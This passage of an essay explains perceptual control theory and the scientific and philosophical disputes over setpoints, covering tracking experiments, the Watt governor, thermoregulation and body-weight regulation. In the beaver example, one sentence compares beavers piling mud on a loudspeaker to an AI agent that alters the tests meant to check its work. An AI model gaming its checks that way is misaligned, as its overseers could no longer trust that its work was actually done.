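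In the full theory, the output of each higher loop sets the references for loops one level down, and only the lowest loops use muscle force. Each perceptual signal above the lowest level combines several from the level below. A visitor pressing a doorbell wants to see Aunt Mary open the door, and therefore wants to hear the bell ring, and therefore wants to feel the button go down. If the bell is broken, the visitor can knock instead, which changes the lower goals but not the highest. Whether this counts as downward causation is open to dispute, because the signal from a higher loop is as physical as any other.

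A hierarchy also makes conflict possible. If two higher loops send different references to the same lower loop, the lower loop settles on a value between them. It works normally, but both higher loops still have an error, and each may push harder against the other. Powers and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be a good person and takes this to mean being both firm and accommodating. They suggest that such conflicts, when unresolved, may be a main cause of psychological problems.

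They propose eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation, through objects, events and relationships, up to principles and "system concepts" such as a sense of self. They still call these levels tentative after more than fifty years of revision. The argument from reflexes supports the idea that some loops set references for others, but not any particular list of levels.

### Zero, positive and negative loop gain

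Powers begins his 1978 analysis without assuming that organisms are control systems. Let *q* be the quantity that an organism senses, *o* its output, and *d* the effect of any disturbance on *q*. Two relations connect them:

*o* = *f*(*q*)

*q* = *g*(*o*) + *d*

The function *f* describes the organism, and *g* describes how its output affects its own input through the environment. Let *q*₀ and *o*₀ be the values of *q* and *o* when there is no disturbance. If *U* is the change in output for each unit of change in input, and *V* the change in input for each unit of change in output, then

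*o* − *o*₀ = *U*(*q* − *q*₀)

*q* − *q*₀ = *V*(*o* − *o*₀) + *d*

Solving these together, as with the equations for the heated room, gives

*q* − *q*₀ = *d*/(1 − *UV*)

The product *UV* is the loop gain. Powers writes it as negative when the output opposes the disturbance, so the heated room's loop gain of 30 is −30 in his notation.

| Loop gain | Change in the input for each unit of disturbance |
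|---|---|
| −30 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no steady state |

When loop gain is zero, a stimulus causes a response, but the response has no effect on the input. This was the standard model in experimental psychology. Powers treats it as a special case that organisms almost never fit, because nearly everything they do changes what they sense next. When loop gain is positive, the output adds to the disturbance. Useful amplification requires a loop gain just below 1, and because muscles tire and surroundings change, a loop that depended on it would always be close to running away. Powers therefore expects positive feedback to be rare in behaviour.

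Powers infers that most behaviour involves large negative loop gains, because organisms respond to small changes, their responses strongly affect what they sense, and they are usually stable. This is an argument about what is likely, and he accepts that only detailed study can settle a particular case.

Many psychologists thought they could keep the older model by treating feedback as a series of separate steps, in which a response produces a result and the result prompts the next response. Powers shows that this treatment fails at high gain. Suppose the heated room would be at 5 degrees without heating, and the heater is off. With a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 30, the error is 15 degrees and the required output is 450 degrees of warming. If the heater supplied all of it before the next reading, the room would be at 455 degrees, and the next required output would be 13,050 degrees of cooling.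 Real outputs take time to change. If the heater moves only 1/31 of the way to the required output in the first step, it warms the room by 14.5 degrees, to the steady state of 19.5. If it moves any smaller or larger fraction below 2/31 at each step, the room still reaches that temperature eventually.

A related doubt was that nerves are too slow for feedback to guide behaviour. Powers and colleagues fitted a control model to a person using a mouse to follow a moving target. The model worked best with a delay of about 133 milliseconds, when its movements differed from the person's by 3.6 per cent of the target's range, compared with 6 per cent without a delay. The control loop therefore did have a delay, but it remained stable.

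### The behavioural illusion

When the loop gain is strongly negative, *q* stays very close to *q*₀, and the environment's equation becomes

*g*(*o*) = *q*₀ − *d*

The function *f*, which describes the organism, no longer appears. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the output will find a precise and repeatable law, but its form comes from *g*, which describes the environment. Powers uses the term "behavioral illusion" for the mistake of reading such a law as a fact about the organism.

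He gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug crosses its line of sight, the bird turns its head to follow, and the angle of the head matches the angle of the bug almost perfectly. The angles match because of geometry, since turning the head moves the bug's image on the retina as far as an equal movement of the bug does. The match doesn't show that the bird's nervous system converts the bug's position into exactly the right muscle commands. If the head followed perfectly, the image would stay still, and the nervous system would have no changing image to convert. The connection from eye to muscle could be irregular and vary from day to day, and the relation between the two angles would look the same as long as the loop gain stayed high.

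Powers applies the same reasoning to a rat that gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. To keep its supply of pellets at *q*₀, the rat has to press at a rate of *nq*₀. At 10 pellets an hour, it would press 50 times an hour when each pellet takes 5 presses, and 200 times when each takes 20. If the experimenter then added 4 free pellets an hour, the rate should fall from 200 to 120, and with 10 free pellets the rat should stop pressing. Simple reinforcement theory, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that produces them, would predict less pressing when each press brings less food. Powers and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day while the number of presses required per gram rose from 20 to 1,000. At 20 grams a day, the rats would have gone from 400 presses a day to 20,000.

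Such an experiment does show that the rat controls its food supply and at what level, but it reveals little about how. The illusion also depends on high loop gain. When the gain is low, or a disturbance changes too fast for the organism to cancel, the remaining errors carry information about *f* that researchers can use to study it.

### Six tracking experiments

To demonstrate these points, Powers gave practised subjects a control stick and a screen showing a short bar of light, the cursor. The cursor's height was the sum of the stick's position and a disturbance, a slowly varying random number generated by a computer that updated the display 60 times a second. Subjects could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor. Each run began with the disturbance off, so that Powers could record where the subject chose to keep the cursor, and then usually continued for a minute with it on.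 He used random disturbances because a critic had suggested that subjects were memorising the smooth waves he had used at first.

In the first experiment, subjects held the cursor level with the centre of the screen. The cursor typically strayed by only about 2 per cent of full scale, and the stick's movements mirrored the disturbance. Powers estimated a loop gain of −30 or stronger. In the second experiment, he asked subjects to hold the cursor in "some other position", and they did so equally well. Since the apparatus was the same, the new value of *q*₀ must have come from the subject.

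In the third experiment, the subject moved the cursor in a slow rhythmic pattern of their choosing instead of holding it at a fixed position. Before the disturbance began, the stick and cursor moved in the same pattern. Once it began, the cursor kept roughly to the pattern while the stick made large irregular movements. Anyone who recorded only the subject's hand would have seen orderly behaviour break down, although the subject was still doing the same thing.

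The fourth experiment tested the behavioural illusion directly. Powers altered the link between stick and cursor so that the stick had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. The relation between disturbance and stick position changed to match the new link, as the equation predicts, while the cursor error stayed at about 2 per cent, and most subjects noticed nothing. In a more extreme version, the link reversed near the centre, which made the feedback positive there. A few subjects complained that the stick was broken, but all of them learned to jump quickly across that region to where the feedback was negative again.

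The last two experiments used four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other way. In the fifth experiment, subjects chose one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered. In the sixth, Powers asked them to keep some other aspect of the display constant without saying what it might be. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found that they could, for example, keep an odd and an even cursor level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could hold constant, but only one at a time, because the stick could move in only one dimension. The apparatus limited which quantities could be controlled, and the subject's attention determined which of them became the controlled variable.

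The correlation between stick position and the disturbance was normally above .99, although subjects could not see the disturbance. Their only information about it came from the cursor they were controlling, yet the correlation between cursor and stick was normally below .1. Powers argues that researchers running a standard psychological experiment would therefore have discarded the one variable through which the disturbance acted.

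Not every feedback system would produce this second result. In the heated room, the heater's output is proportional to the error, so an accurate enough thermometer would show a perfect correlation between them. Powers's data suggested that stick position depended on the error accumulated over time, as in integral control. A quantity that fluctuates around a steady value has almost no correlation with its own running total, so the cursor could guide the hand throughout even though the cursor and stick positions at any given moment appeared unrelated.

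Powers reported typical results in general terms and judged the patterns in the third experiment by eye. The experiments are convincing evidence that people can control what they see on a screen, but they cannot show that all behaviour works this way.

### The test for the controlled variable

If actions reflect disturbances more than purposes, watching what an organism does is a poor way to discover its goal. Powers proposed disturbing things instead and seeing which of them the organism protects. With the details that Powers and colleagues add, the test for the controlled variable has six steps:

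1. Guess what the organism might be controlling, trying to see the situation from its point of view.
2. Choose a disturbance that would change this quantity, and work out how much it would change if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure what happens to the quantity.
4. If it changes as much as predicted, reject the guess and try another.
5. If it changes much less, check that the organism's own actions are cancelling the disturbance.
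6. Block the organism's ability to sense the quantity. If the organism was controlling it, control should now fail.

In the four-cursor experiments, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the stick and the disturbance moved independently, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His measure of stability is zero when the two agree and negative when the cursor varies less than expected. The controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others came close to zero in ten-minute runs. Participants could no longer control the cursor when it was covered with a strip of cardboard, but covering any of the others made no difference.

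The last step would also show that the heating device with only an outdoor thermometer does not control the room's temperature. The device does not sense that temperature, so an investigator would have no perception of it to block.

Powers and colleagues also describe a use of the test on beavers. If beavers build dams to silence running water, they should act against the sound even where no water is escaping. When researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the speaker. The mud reduced the noise but was otherwise useless, which shows what can go wrong when a system controls what it senses. A similar problem arises when an AI agent alters the tests that are supposed to check its work.

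The test helps with Scheffler's problem that one pattern of behaviour can fit several goals, because an investigator can disturb each candidate quantity separately. It cannot distinguish between quantities that always change together, and investigators can test only the quantities they have thought of. A controlled quantity can also look uncontrolled if its reference changes during the test. For example, the rhythmically moving cursor would look uncontrolled to an investigator who expected it to be held in a fixed position.

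### An untrained controller for two video games

Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, applied the theory to Breakout and Pong, two games from a standard set of tests for machine learning. In both games, a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Gulrez and Mansell's controller played without any practice, whereas learning systems of the time needed millions of frames of it.

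The controller consisted of four loops. The highest compared the distance between paddle and ball with a reference of zero. Its error set the reference for the paddle's direction, the error in direction set the reference for its position, and the error in position set the reference for pressing a button. All the gains were 1. The controller's best Breakout score was 862, close to the human record of 864 that Gulrez and Mansell list, while the best score of DQN, a well-known learning system, was 401. In the version of Pong that skips frames, the controller's best score was 18, while most of the learning systems reached the maximum of 21.

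These results show that a small hierarchy of feedback loops can play both games well. But the designers had already solved much of the problem by writing the software that located the ball and paddle and choosing the distance between them as the variable to control. The learning systems had to discover both from the screen. Both games also reward a player just for staying under the ball. Near the end of Breakout, when only one or two bricks remained, play often got stuck in one position and the controller usually lost a life. The results don't suggest how a system would find the right variable to control in an unfamiliar game.

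### Where the goals come from

In 1991, the psychologist Edwin Locke rejected control theory as an account of human motivation. He wrote that "self-regulation" applies to a machine only as a metaphor, since the machine has no goals of its own and people install the mechanisms that regulate it. Klein replied in the same issue of the journal with *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior* (1991). He agreed that the early mechanical models did not describe people adequately, but argued that the theory's essential part is the negative feedback loop, which does not need a fixed setpoint or a single way of responding to error.

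This defends the use of feedback to explain people, which was Klein's aim, but it does not refute Locke's remark about machines. Powers would have agreed with Locke that a thermostat's reference comes from somebody else. But Powers thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was where the reference comes from, whereas Locke denied that the machine has a goal at all.

Locke's other main objection was that control systems only reduce discrepancies, while people also create them by setting themselves harder goals, as runners often do after reaching a target time. Klein answered with the example of a salesperson who has to sell $100,000 worth of goods in a quarter, or about $33,000 a month, but sells only $20,000 worth in the first month. The salesperson now has to sell $40,000 worth in each of the remaining months, and so adopts a harder monthly goal to reduce an error in the quarterly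 one. Klein added that people often settle for "good enough", and that if they naturally set themselves challenging goals, employers would not need programmes to encourage it.

The salesperson's case shows that a hierarchy of loops can produce harder goals. But it explains each goal by a higher one, and Klein acknowledged that this chain ends in abstract standards such as moral principles, whose origin control theory may not explain, though he pointed out that rival theories don't explain it either. Powers and colleagues offer a partial answer, a process they call reorganisation. Some references, such as the one for body temperature, are inherited. When one of these basic quantities stays far from its reference, the nervous system randomly changes its own connections until the error shrinks, and the new arrangement then persists. This could explain how an animal comes to control new things,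 but it is much less clear how the process could lead from inherited references like body temperature to moral principles.

Albert Bandura and Locke renewed the objection in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They argued that people first create a discrepancy by taking on a challenge and then work to reduce it, and that confidence in their own ability, which Bandura called self-efficacy, helps them do both. They cited nine meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many others, as evidence that confidence and personal goals improve performance. Their conclusion contradicted experiments by the psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver, in which greater confidence sometimes went with worse performance.

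Vancouver's experiments used Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from the feedback on each guess. He proposed that players have a subgoal of thinking through that feedback, and that confidence makes them believe they have already done so. They then perceive a smaller error and put in less thought. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver answers twenty criticisms of these and later studies and concedes five, which he considers trivial. One criticism was that Mastermind is largely guesswork. He replies that players differed consistently in skill, and that their average confidence correlated at .54 with their average performance.

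That correlation suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. More confident people may perform better than less confident ones, while the same person tries less hard when unusually confident. *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance* later presented a model in which confidence can help, harm or make no difference, depending on which of several processes is at work. But the experiments on confidence do little to settle where people's highest goals come from. Vancouver points out that both theories include a hierarchy of goals and predict that people with higher goals perform better, so evidence that goals improve performance does not favour either one.

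### The dispute over the speed-curvature law

When people draw a curve, they slow down at tight bends. Their speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius at each point, so they take a bend with one-eighth of the radius at about half the speed. Researchers call this a power law and have usually looked for its cause in the brain or the body. Richard Marken and Dennis Shaffer argued in 2017 that the law is a behavioural illusion. Their critics included Martin Taylor, who had co-written the 2011 account of perceptual control theory with Marken and Powers.

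Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, answer the critics with an experiment and some algebra. A person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a computer disturbed the cursor's motion. The exponent relating speed to radius was 0.3 for the cursor, close to the expected one-third, but 0.05 for the mouse. The cursor's path therefore followed the law, although the hand's movement did not. This is good evidence against the law being a property of the muscle forces. It leaves open whether the law describes the path the person intended the cursor to take, which Powers would call a changing reference.

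The algebra begins from the way researchers calculate speed and curvature. If *V* is speed, *R* is the radius of the curve, and *D* is a quantity that they calculate from the movement's velocity and acceleration, then for any movement at all

*V* = *R*^(1/3) × *D*^(1/3)

Marken and Shaffer argue that researchers find an exponent near one-third because they leave *D* out of their analysis, and that any departure from one-third depends on how *D* varies with the curve. The critics object that an equation true of every movement cannot explain why people move in one way rather than another. Their case is strong, because a dot that travels round an ellipse at constant speed also satisfies the equation, with *D* falling as *R* rises, yet its exponent is zero. The equation gives an exponent of one-third only if *D* does not vary systematically with *R*, so it remains to be explained why human movements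 so often meet that condition.

Marken and Shaffer come close to accepting this. They suggest that people may control a perception related to *D*, and they agree with Taylor that control of some perception might account for the law. If so, the law would be a clue to a controlled variable, which is what Powers wanted psychologists to look for. The law also differs from Powers's examples of the illusion because it relates speed and curvature, two features of a single path, while his examples relate a disturbance to an output.

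The limits of a control system may also contribute to the law. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes a robot following a target that moved round an ellipse at constant speed. At low speeds the arm matched the target's speed. At the highest speed it fell short, and its path showed an exponent of about one-third although the target's did not, so in that case the law came from the loop's tracking error.

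Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, conclude that the law's origin remains unknown, and list statistical illusion alongside neural and biomechanical explanations. They also find that common methods of analysis can create the law where it does not exist. For example, passing a constant-speed ellipse through a standard smoothing filter can produce an exponent of one-third. This partly supports Marken and Shaffer's suspicion of an artefact, though on different grounds. But Fraser and colleagues also report that the exponent varies with the shape people draw, and shifts in people with Parkinson's disease before medication and in healthy people given a drug that blocks dopamine. If better methods confirm those shifts, the exponent must depend partly on the person making the movement.

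## Whether a setpoint is a part of the system or a description of it

Powers's theory requires a reference signal inside the organism, and a thermostat has a dial that sets its target temperature. Other feedback systems settle at a steady value without any internal signal for it, though an observer can still calculate that value and call it the system's goal. Engineers, physiologists and philosophers disagree about which systems contain a setpoint and which only appear to, and they have often used the Watt governor as their example.

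### How the Watt governor works

A steam engine might drive several looms at once. Connecting another loom made the engine work harder and slowed it down, which disturbed the looms already running. The governor corrects for this as follows:

1. The engine turns a vertical spindle through gears, so the spindle's speed is proportional to the engine's.
2. Two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
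3. The rising arms move a sleeve and a linkage that partly close the steam valve.
4. With less steam the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

When someone connects another loom, the engine slows, the governor's arms fall and more steam enters. The engine stops slowing once the turning force (torque) from the steam equals the torque needed to drive the looms.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard set of equations for this. Let *θ* be the angle between the arms and the vertical, *L* the load's torque, and *k* the steam's torque when the arms hang straight down and the valve is fully open. Let *s* be the spindle's speed, *l* the length of the arms and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Once the engine has settled,

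*k* cos *θ* = *L*

*s*² = *g*/(*l* cos *θ*)

The first equation balances the steam against the load. The second gives the speed at which the spinning balls hold the arms at angle *θ*. Together they give

*s*² = *gk*/(*lL*)

The settled speed therefore falls as the load rises, in inverse proportion to the square root of the load. If the arms are 18 centimetres long and the load is half of *k*, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 100 times a minute. If the load then increases by a tenth, the arms settle at about 57 degrees and the speed drops to about 95. It can't return to 100, because at that speed the arms would rise back to 60 degrees and the valve would admit too little steam for the new load. A linkage that moved the valve further for the same movement of the arms would reduce the drop, as a higher gain did in the heated room, but would not remove it.

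### How integral control removes the error

The governor's steam supply depends only on the present position of its arms. An integral controller also takes account of past errors, by adding them up. Suppose that at each step a thermostat changes the heater's output *o* by *c*(*r* − *q*), where *c* is a constant, and that the room's temperature is again *q* = *o* + *d*. Write *e* for the error, *r* − *q*. If the disturbance *d* stays the same, the room warms by exactly as much as the output rises, so

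new *q* = *q* + *ce*

new *e* = *r* − (*q* + *ce*) = (1 − *c*)*e*

Each step multiplies the error by (1 − *c*), so after *n* steps the error is (1 − *c*)ⁿ times its original size. It shrinks toward zero if *c* is between 0 and 2, because 1 − *c* is then between −1 and 1. Since *d* has dropped out of the calculation, the room reaches exactly 20 degrees in any steady weather the heater can handle.

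For a room that starts at 5 degrees, with a heater that can also cool, the errors are:

| Step | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1.5 | *c* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −50.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 75.9 |

If *c* is 1, the error disappears in one step. If *c* is 2, the room's temperature swings between 5 and 35 degrees forever.

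The derivation assumes a constant disturbance. If the weather outside cools by 0.1 degrees at every step and *c* is 0.5, the error settles at 0.2 degrees, because each correction then only offsets the latest cooling.

Integral control can hold the room at exactly 20, which proportional control cannot do, because it has a memory. The heater has to supply 15 degrees of warming when the unheated room would be at 5, and 25 degrees when it would be at −5. The error is zero in both cases, so a controller whose output depended only on the present error would produce the same output both times. Something else in the controller must therefore differ between the two days, and in an integral controller it is the running total of past corrections. The only alternative is to measure the disturbance directly, as the device with the outdoor thermometer did.

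### Weinberger's argument about intrinsic setpoints

Weinberger bases an argument about goals on this difference. The engine settles at a different speed under each load, so the symbol for "desired" speed in textbook treatments of the governor, which looks like a setpoint, doesn't stand for any one speed. He concludes that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. An integral controller returns to the same value after each change of load, which requires it to keep track of its past deviations from that value. In his view, it therefore has a setpoint in a sense that the governor doesn't.

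He supports this by analysing what causes what over different lengths of time, beginning with a bathtub. Suppose water runs in at 10 litres a minute and drains at the same rate, so the level is steady. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the level then falls, reducing the pressure until the outflow is back to 10 litres a minute. In the long run, the inflow determines the outflow, and the size of the drain affects only the depth. Similarly, the load on a governed engine determines its steam supply in the long run. If someone held the engine's speed fixed by other means, the governor's arms would stop moving and a heavier load would no longer bring more steam. For Weinberger, the governor's main function is to match the steam to the load, and it can do this only because the speed is free to vary.

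He is right that the governor has no part that stands for a desired speed. His contrast between the two kinds of controller is weaker, because an integral controller also matches supply to demand. For example, the room in the table ends up with exactly the heat the weather requires. Any such system that settles must do the same, since otherwise its speed or temperature would still be changing.

Holding a value exactly is also different from having a part that stands for that value. The proportional thermostat described at the start has a clear reference, a dial set to 20, yet it holds the room at 19.5. A system can also hold a value exactly when none of its parts stands for it. For example, a heater's power could be proportional to the depth of water in a tank, with a tap adding 10 litres an hour and a pump removing half a litre an hour for each degree of room temperature. If the room is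 too warm, the pump removes more than the tap adds, the water level falls and the heater weakens. The level is steady only when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, whatever the weather, so this is integral control. But no part is set to 20, which is the ratio of 10 to one half. Opening the tap to 11 litres an hour would raise the room to 22 degrees, and fitting a pump that removes 0.625 litres an hour per degree would lower it to 16.

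An engineer could call the tap's flow the reference signal, which would be sensible if the tap was the part people adjusted. The water and the pump would behave the same without that label. So a loop that holds an exact value under different constant loads must contain a memory or a sensor for the load, but it need not contain a separate signal for the target. Neither fact settles whose goal the target is, since somebody chose the tap and the pump.

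### Whether the body has a setpoint for temperature

Physiologists have argued for decades over a similar question about body temperature. The early models, from the 1960s, put a single controller in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The controller compared the temperature there with a reference value and directed sweating, shivering and every other response. Some neurons in the hypothalamus fire at the same rate whatever their temperature, and these seemed a likely source of the reference value.

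The idea of a setpoint explained many observations about temperature regulation. A person with a fever shivers and looks for blankets despite already being hotter than normal, which makes sense if the setpoint has risen. *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases, including the low but stable body temperature of hibernating mammals and the sweating in a menopausal hot flush, which starts before body temperature changes.

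Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that each response has its own loop, with its own sensors, nerve pathways and threshold, rather than sharing a single controller. His best evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. In shock caused by bacterial toxins, the hypothalamic temperature at which animals start to produce extra heat against the cold falls by about 2 degrees, but the temperature at which tail blood vessels widen to release heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Critics replied that an animal in shock needs narrow vessels to keep up its blood pressure, so the vessels are not free to take part in temperature control. Romanovsky accepts that there may be a good reason for the difference, but points out that the thresholds still moved independently, which a single shared setpoint would not allow.

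Separate loops still have to work together, since an animal that shivered and sweated at once would waste energy and water. Romanovsky suggests that body temperature itself coordinates them. Shivering warms the body and stops once the temperature rises to the threshold for shivering. Sweating starts only if the temperature reaches a higher threshold, so no central part has to keep the two responses apart. He proposes the term "balance point" for the temperature at which the body settles, because "setpoint" makes people look for a reference signal that doesn't exist.

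Mitchell and colleagues agree that there is no reference signal, and illustrate this with a water tank that has one float-operated valve to let water in and another to let it out. When extra water flows in, the level rises until the outlet valve has opened far enough to release it, then stays at the new height. Body temperature behaves similarly. If sweating started at 37 degrees and removed 200 watts of heat for each degree above that, a person who had to lose 100 watts by sweating would settle at 37.5 degrees, and one who had to lose 200 watts would settle at 38. Bringing the temperature back to 37 would stop the sweating, and heat would build up again. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that mammals and birds never operate at a setpoint, because their metabolism always produces heat that they have to lose.

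The same account explains fever, with the thresholds taking the place of the older theory's reference signal. If the thresholds for shivering and sweating both rise by 2°C, a body at 37.5°C will be cold enough to shiver, and its temperature will settle about 2°C higher than before.

Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the word "setpoint" for the threshold of each separate response, which they say was its original meaning in the field. Much of their disagreement with Romanovsky is therefore about vocabulary. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) applies "setpoint" to each response and "balance point" to the body as a whole.

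It is harder to say which temperature the body controls. Warming or cooling the hypothalamus by about 1 degree can set off the full range of automatic responses in mammals, but the temperature of a freely moving pig's hypothalamus often changes by that much with no visible response. In goats, sensors in the trunk and the brain contribute about equally. Mitchell and colleagues show that the steadiest temperature is not necessarily the controlled one. If a thermostat controls the temperature of a water bath, the temperature of water in an insulated flask standing in the bath will vary even less than the bath's, although no sensor detects it. Powers's test would show that the flask's temperature is not controlled, because the heater would not respond if the water in the flask were warmed directly.

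### Whether the body has a setpoint for weight

The evidence on body weight is more evenly balanced. People who diet become hungry and often regain the weight, as though the body were defending it. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes animals that researchers overfed through tubes. Once the overfeeding stopped, the animals ate little until their weight returned to normal, and two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

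A person's weight can return to an old value without a setpoint, because a heavier body uses more energy. Suppose a person eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and uses 30 for each kilogram of body weight. The person's weight will settle at 80 kilograms, where intake and use are equal. If the person overeats for a month and then returns to the usual diet, their weight will drift back to 80 kilograms without any part of the body measuring weight. Researchers call this value a settling point. A permanent increase of 150 kilocalories a day would move it to 85 kilograms.

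The settling-point model explains the drift but not why the monkeys stopped eating, since it takes food intake as given. Something in their bodies must have responded to the extra weight or the extra food. This shows only that there is feedback, which David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued in 1977 could regulate weight with or without a setpoint. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a commentary from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, they held that only discovering the neural process itself would justify belief in a setpoint, and forty years later nobody had found one.

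Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, raise two further difficulties for the setpoint. First, fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which the brain can use to gauge roughly how much fat the body has. Mice and people who lack leptin eat enormous amounts and become very obese, yet giving extra leptin to those who already have it reduces their weight only modestly. A system with a setpoint would be expected to respond strongly in both directions, as a thermostat does to cold and heat. Second, people in the United States gain about 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards.

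Speakman and Elmquist prefer a model with two intervention points. The body resists further loss below the lower point and further gain above the upper one, and between them weight follows diet and circumstances. This explains the holiday gain and the weak response to extra leptin as well as the hunger of dieters. Defenders of the setpoint can reply that it moves, and *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* (2025) reports evidence that long-term overeating shifts it upwards. That may be true, but a setpoint that can move to wherever a person's weight has gone would fit any weight history, so the theory needs a way to measure the setpoint independently of weight.

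*Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (2026) combines results from people who stopped taking weight-loss drugs that act on the hormone receptor GLP-1, and finds that after a year they had regained 60 per cent of the weight they had lost. The regain slowed over time, and the estimated curve levelled off below the starting weight. Regain alone doesn't show which model is right, because both predict it. A setpoint would push weight back up, but so would an appetite that returned to normal when the drug wore off.

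*Models of body weight and fatness regulation* describes a way to combine the setpoint and settling point models by treating them as two ends of a scale of feedback gain. At zero gain, diet and surroundings determine the weight, and at very high gain the setpoint does. This makes the dispute easier to investigate, because researchers can measure how strongly the body opposes a change in weight. But that measurement doesn't establish whether the setpoint is a part of the system, since a strong response doesn't show that any part of the brain carries a signal for the target weight.

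### Whether the governor represents anything

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists in 1995. He asked how someone who thought of the mind as a computer would regulate a steam engine. As Weinberger describes the argument, such a designer would build one module to measure the engine's speed and another to adjust the steam. The governor does the job without separate modules. Van Gelder concluded that it contains no representation of the engine's speed, and suggested that much of cognition might work without representations too.

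William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle rises and falls with the speed, and the valve responds to the angle because of that connection. This is a reasonable use of "represents", though the angle matches the speed exactly only when the engine has settled, since the arms take time to move. But even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the speed the engine has, and he pointed to nothing that represents a setpoint, the speed it ought to have.

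Baltieri and colleagues show how easily an observer can supply the missing goal. They use active inference, a theory in which an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense, and acts to make its sensations match the predictions. They treat the governor as an agent that senses the angle of its own arms and expects this angle to return quickly to a particular value, *θ*₀. If the expectation is strong enough, the agent's estimate stays at *θ*₀ whatever the arms do, so it can reduce its prediction error only by acting. Its action then changes at the rate

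−*C*(*θ* − *θ*₀)

where *C* is a constant. The ordinary mechanics of the engine, for small movements around its settled state, give exactly the same formula for the rate at which the engine's speed changes. In the mechanical version, *C* depends on the steam's torque, the settled angle and the inertia of the flywheel.

Baltieri and colleagues chose the agent's constants to produce the match, so it is less surprising than it looks. They say that the governor only behaves as if it had expectations, and that looking for the agent's model inside the machine would be a category mistake. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its surroundings.

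The goal that their model assigns to the governor also depends on the load, because *θ*₀ is the angle at which the arms will settle. In the earlier example, this is 60 degrees for one load and about 57 for a load a tenth heavier, so the agent's goal changes whenever someone connects another loom. The same method works for almost any stable system. If a quantity *x* returns to some value *x*₀ at a rate proportional to its distance from that value, we can always describe the system as reducing the squared error (*x* − *x*₀)². A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature fits this description.

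*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. An observer can treat the governor as being a model of its engine, since its arms follow the engine's speed. The claim that a system has a model is stronger, and is justified if it leads to testable predictions that one would not otherwise have made. The same standard works for setpoints. If the governor had a setpoint of 100 turns a minute, one would expect the engine to return to that speed under a heavier load, a prediction that is wrong for the governor but right for an integral controller.

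### What the good regulator theorem proves

Two mathematical results seem to show that successful control requires an internal model. The better known is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. Conant and Ashby measured uniformity by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

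The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes more uniform by using only one of the responses, so it was not among the best. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator could drop one response without changing its outcomes, so it was not the simplest.

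"Model" in the title means only this rule from states to responses. A heater that supplies 5 degrees of warming in mild weather, 15 in cool weather and 25 in cold weather is a model of the weather in this sense. In a deep cellar, where one setting gives the same temperature all year, the simplest good regulator is a heater that nobody adjusts, and that heater is also a model under the theorem. The theorem does not show that a regulator contains anything like a map or a description of its surroundings. It also does not specify a setpoint, because a room that is always at 30 degrees has the same entropy as one that is always at 20.

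Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, apply the theorem to world models in artificial intelligence, the compressed internal representations that some learning systems use to predict their surroundings. They take good regulation to require a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's, and warn that a regulator with far too few states will miss possible outcomes, while one with far too many will introduce ambiguity. A one-to-one match may be good advice for designers, but it is more than Conant and Ashby proved. Their rule allows many states to share a response, as when a furnace is fully on at every temperature below a certain point. Alicea and colleagues also doubt that regulation involves purpose, and warn that many behaviours only look purposeful. They recommend thinking of intelligence as good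 regulation without a purpose, which is close to the deflationary view.

### What the internal model principle proves

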